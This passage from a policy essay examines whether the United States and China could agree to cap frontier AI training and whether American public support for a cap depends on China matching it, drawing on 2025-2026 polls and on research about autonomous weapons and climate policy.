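The Geneva talks are a poor guide to whether the United States and China could agree to limit frontier models. Russia did the most to block a binding treaty, but it is not a leading developer of frontier AI, and a two-country cap would not need its consent. Autonomous weapons are also relatively cheap to make, as campaigners point out, so a large and growing number of states can build them. Training frontier models, by contrast, still depends on chips that a few governments could control.

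The American position is more relevant. While China expressed openness to a protocol, the United States continued to resist binding rules, and its stated objection was to new law, not to a lack of Chinese restraint. If it rejects a limit on a particular use for that reason, a Chinese offer might not persuade it to accept a much more demanding limit on capabilities. An American official could answer that China had abstained on the October resolution and never said which conditions would have to "mature". That is a fair reason to doubt China's sincerity, which negotiators could have tested by asking China to name its terms.

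India's wish to protect research and development points to a further problem with capping AI capabilities. Governments that disagree about how to use autonomous weapons can compromise more easily if each remains free to develop the technology, and a cap would remove that freedom.

The agreement on nuclear decisions shows that the two rivals can make matching promises, even without verification, when each has little to lose. They would also have little to lose from Amodei's narrowest proposal, a ban on AI assistance with biological weapons.

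Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in mid-December. If they put their understanding in writing, they will have to decide which military actions are "major" and how much a person must do to be "involved". A training cap would raise similar questions, such as which computations count towards the limit, but it would also require them to agree on inspectors.

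## Whether the public makes its support depend on other countries

An American president who capped AI training would have to defend the cap to voters while opponents warned that China was about to take the lead. That warning would be hardest to answer if China had not accepted a matching cap. Most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast, but few polls ask whether they would still want a slowdown if China continued at full speed.

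People can care about what China does without making their support depend on it. One person might prefer a joint limit but still accept an American one if no deal were possible, while another would refuse any limit that China hadn't matched. Separately, people who supported a joint limit when it began might not want to keep it if China broke it.

To find out how many people make their support depend on other countries, a pollster has to ask about both a one-sided limit and a joint one. Suppose 70% support a limit that China matches and 55% support an American limit that it doesn't. Then at least 15% support a limit only if China matches it. The share could be as high as 45%, but only if 30% supported the one-sided limit and opposed the joint one, which is unlikely even though some people distrust any deal with China.

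### Choosing between caution and the race

Most Americans choose caution when pollsters ask them to pick between caution and speed. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten favoured a careful approach to manage the risks and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In June 2026 the public affairs firm Narrative Strategies asked 1,033 registered voters whether the United States should hurry, to become the world leader in AI and gain the benefits, or "move carefully", to understand and limit the risks. Voters preferred moving carefully by 68% to 25%, and Republicans by 62% to 33%.

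Neither question includes the premise that caution would make the United States lose its lead, so respondents who think the country can be careful and still win could choose caution without giving anything up.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters, and most preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026). More Republicans supported regulation on those terms than opposed it. The firm had found a similar majority in March 2025, when it asked 2,299 voters about rules that might make American companies less competitive. But Swartz gives no percentages, so the majorities may be narrow, and "stricter rules" could mean data protection laws that hardly slow development.

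A Politico poll in September 2026 asked more directly about slowing down and found less support. Although 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk (Politico's summary, quoted in Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Many, particularly Trump's voters, also prioritized keeping a lead over other countries.

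These polls are all about adopting a limit. They contradict the claim that voters would overwhelmingly reject one because of China, but the Politico result suggests that a president could not count on a comfortable majority for a slowdown that might make the country lose its lead.

### How much the mention of China matters

Support for slowing down also varies widely among polls that leave other countries out. Hendrix (2026), in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*, collected five from 2026:

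| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 1,005 registered voters | The pace at which AI use is growing | 59% too quick |
| CBS News/YouGov, September | 2,051 adults | What American AI companies should do about the speed of development | 43% slow down, 12% stop |
| Quinnipiac University, September | 1,202 adults | Whether companies should slow or stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems | 47% slow down, 30% stop |
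| AP-NORC, September | 2,140 adults | The pace of AI development in the United States | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov, October | 1,381 registered voters | The speed of AI's advance | 71% too quick |

In polls taken within two weeks of each other, 55% of CBS's respondents and 77% of Quinnipiac's favoured slowing or stopping. Quinnipiac's question included a reason to stop and a point at which companies could start again, which probably explains much of the gap. If wording can make that much difference, comparing a poll that mentions China with one that doesn't cannot show how much China affects support.

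Support also depends on the alternatives offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters about banning AI systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The institute's description of the ban does not mention what China would do. Another advocacy group, the Future of Life Institute, found that 64% of adults wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers could prove it safe.

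A better test would change only what people hear about China. America's New Majority Project, founded by the former Republican House Speaker Newt Gingrich, came fairly close. It asked people what AI policy they preferred, then asked again after they had considered the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI. Support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points to 33%, while 50% still preferred limits.

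About one answer in seven therefore changed after the warning about China, and limits remained the more popular option. But everyone in the survey received the warning, so there was no comparison group, and some people may have changed their answers because they could tell what interested the pollster. The pollster also told people about a threat rather than offering them a choice between a limit that China had matched and one that it hadn't.

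People can find an argument against a policy convincing and still support the policy. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,202 adults read five arguments for and five against testing AI programs before anyone could use them for important decisions such as approving loans. Sixty per cent found it convincing that anticipating every harm would hurt innovation, yet 79% favoured the tests. None of the ten arguments concerned foreign competition, and the tests would restrict what people use AI for, so the result might not apply to a cap on capabilities.

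### Wanting a slowdown and a lead

Many Americans want their country both to slow AI development and to stay ahead of China. In a September survey, 55% favored slowing or stopping, and most people thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Some may expect export controls to hold China back, or hope for a joint slowdown. The survey did not ask which goal people would give up, so others may never have compared the two.

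When people rate goals separately, they put controlling AI above competing with China. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the newspaper that she did not accept the argument that "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

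The Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found about as much concern about leadership. Of the 3,488 adults it surveyed in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call it extremely or very important (54% to 34%). CBS found a similar divide, with 68% of Democrats but only 41% of Republicans favouring slowing or stopping AI development. A Republican president who tried to do either would therefore face more resistance from his own voters than the national figures suggest.

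Americans also disagree with their officials about who is ahead in AI. In the Pew Research Center survey, 36% thought China was more advanced, 12% thought the United States was, 18% called them equal and 33% weren't sure. Amodei's case for slowing down by no more than the American lead will puzzle voters who don't think the United States has a lead. They might fear that a slowdown would leave the country even further behind, so a president who wanted to slow down would first have to persuade them that the United States was ahead.

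### Support for acting with other countries

Polls about international cooperation usually leave out what would happen if it failed. In a May poll of 1,002 registered voters, Fox News (2026) found that 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries, while 49% wanted it to act independently. About six in ten Democrats chose coordination, and about six in ten Republicans chose independence. Someone who chose independence might want stricter rules than other countries would accept, or no rules at all, so the poll does not measure how many voters would reject a limit that applied only to the United States.

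The AI Policy Institute found that 55% supported coordinating standards with allies, which would leave out China, and 26% opposed it. In an older poll by the institute, which Time reported in July 2024, 50% of voters wanted the United States to use its lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, while 23% wanted it to race China. Those who chose a limit on every country may still have accepted a limit on the United States alone if enforcement abroad had failed.

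Americans may be reluctant to rely on a Chinese promise. In the survey by America's New Majority Project, only 4% of respondents had a great deal of trust in the Chinese Communist Party to comply. This distrust could reduce support for a joint limit unless its supporters could point to inspections.

### When other countries build autonomous weapons

In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), the political scientist Michael Horowitz used experiments to test whether foreign rivals affect support for autonomous weapons. Earlier polls had found that most Americans opposed these weapons, but had asked about them without any context. Horowitz varied the circumstances that people read about. Those who read that other countries or non-state groups were developing the weapons were significantly more willing to have the United States develop them. People were also much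 more willing to use the weapons when doing so would protect American troops.

This is an early result about a type of weapon, and Horowitz did not ask people to choose between a joint ban and a one-sided one. But because he compared people who had read different versions, the result is better evidence than a single poll would be that a rival's conduct can affect public support.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, but it did not repeat that test. Its six scenarios differed in how lethal the military systems were and how much control humans had. People who thought AI was beneficial were more supportive of military AI. Unexpectedly, people who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, so people who worry about AI do not necessarily support restraint.

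Chinese respondents answered that survey, but there seems to be no comparable evidence on whether Chinese citizens would support a limit on AI capabilities while American laboratories continued without one. Chinese leaders do not face competitive national elections, but they may still care whether the public sees a limit as a concession to the United States.

### What climate policy suggests

Researchers have studied conditional support much more thoroughly for climate policy. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz examined opinion in the United States and 25 other countries. They found little enthusiasm for a policy of cutting fossil fuel use if and only if other countries did the same. People were more willing to pressure polluters through economic sanctions or public shaming, especially when the polluters were violating a treaty.

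Michael Bechtel, Kenneth Scheve and Elisabeth van Lieshout found in *Improving Public Support for Climate Action through Multilateralism* (2022) that support for costly climate policies was higher when other countries adopted them too. This is compatible with Tingley and Tomz's result, because people can prefer a policy that other countries share and still support one that their country adopts alone.

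A rival's failure to do its part may not change many minds either. Liam Beiser-McGrath and Thomas Bernauer ran survey experiments in China and the United States for *Commitment Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (2019). As the title indicates, they expected public support for the agreement to hold even if other countries failed to meet their commitments.

Support for limiting AI might be more fragile than support for cutting emissions because a rival can use AI to gain military power. A country that cuts its emissions reduces warming slightly whatever others do, and may also get cleaner air. If its neighbours burn more coal, that does not enable them to defeat it in a war. Governments can also usually detect another country's missed emissions target before it does them much harm, whereas a secret AI project might give its owner a large advantage before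 anyone finds it.

The comparison with climate policy is closer for people who mainly fear losing control of AI. If an American laboratory stops a dangerous project, it removes that project's share of the risk even if China continues, much as one country's emission cuts help while others pollute. A voter who mainly fears Chinese drones has less reason to think that stopping alone helps. Whether the climate results apply to AI therefore depends partly on which danger voters have in mind, and a president could influence that.

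Tingley and Tomz's findings also suggest a way to respond to a breach without immediately abandoning the limit. If China broke a joint limit on AI, the United States could tighten export controls on chips before letting its own developers resume. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 61% of Democrats and 72% of Republicans supported controls on exporting AI to adversaries, though the question did not describe them as a penalty for cheating.

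None of these AI polls includes a question about whether people would want to keep a limit if China agreed to it and then cheated. A pollster could find out fairly cheaply by telling one group of respondents that China had accepted the same limit as the United States, another that it had refused, and a third that it had accepted and then secretly broken the limit. With 500 people in each group, a difference between two groups of more than about six percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance. The same experiment in China would be harder to interpret, since people there might hesitate to disagree with their government.
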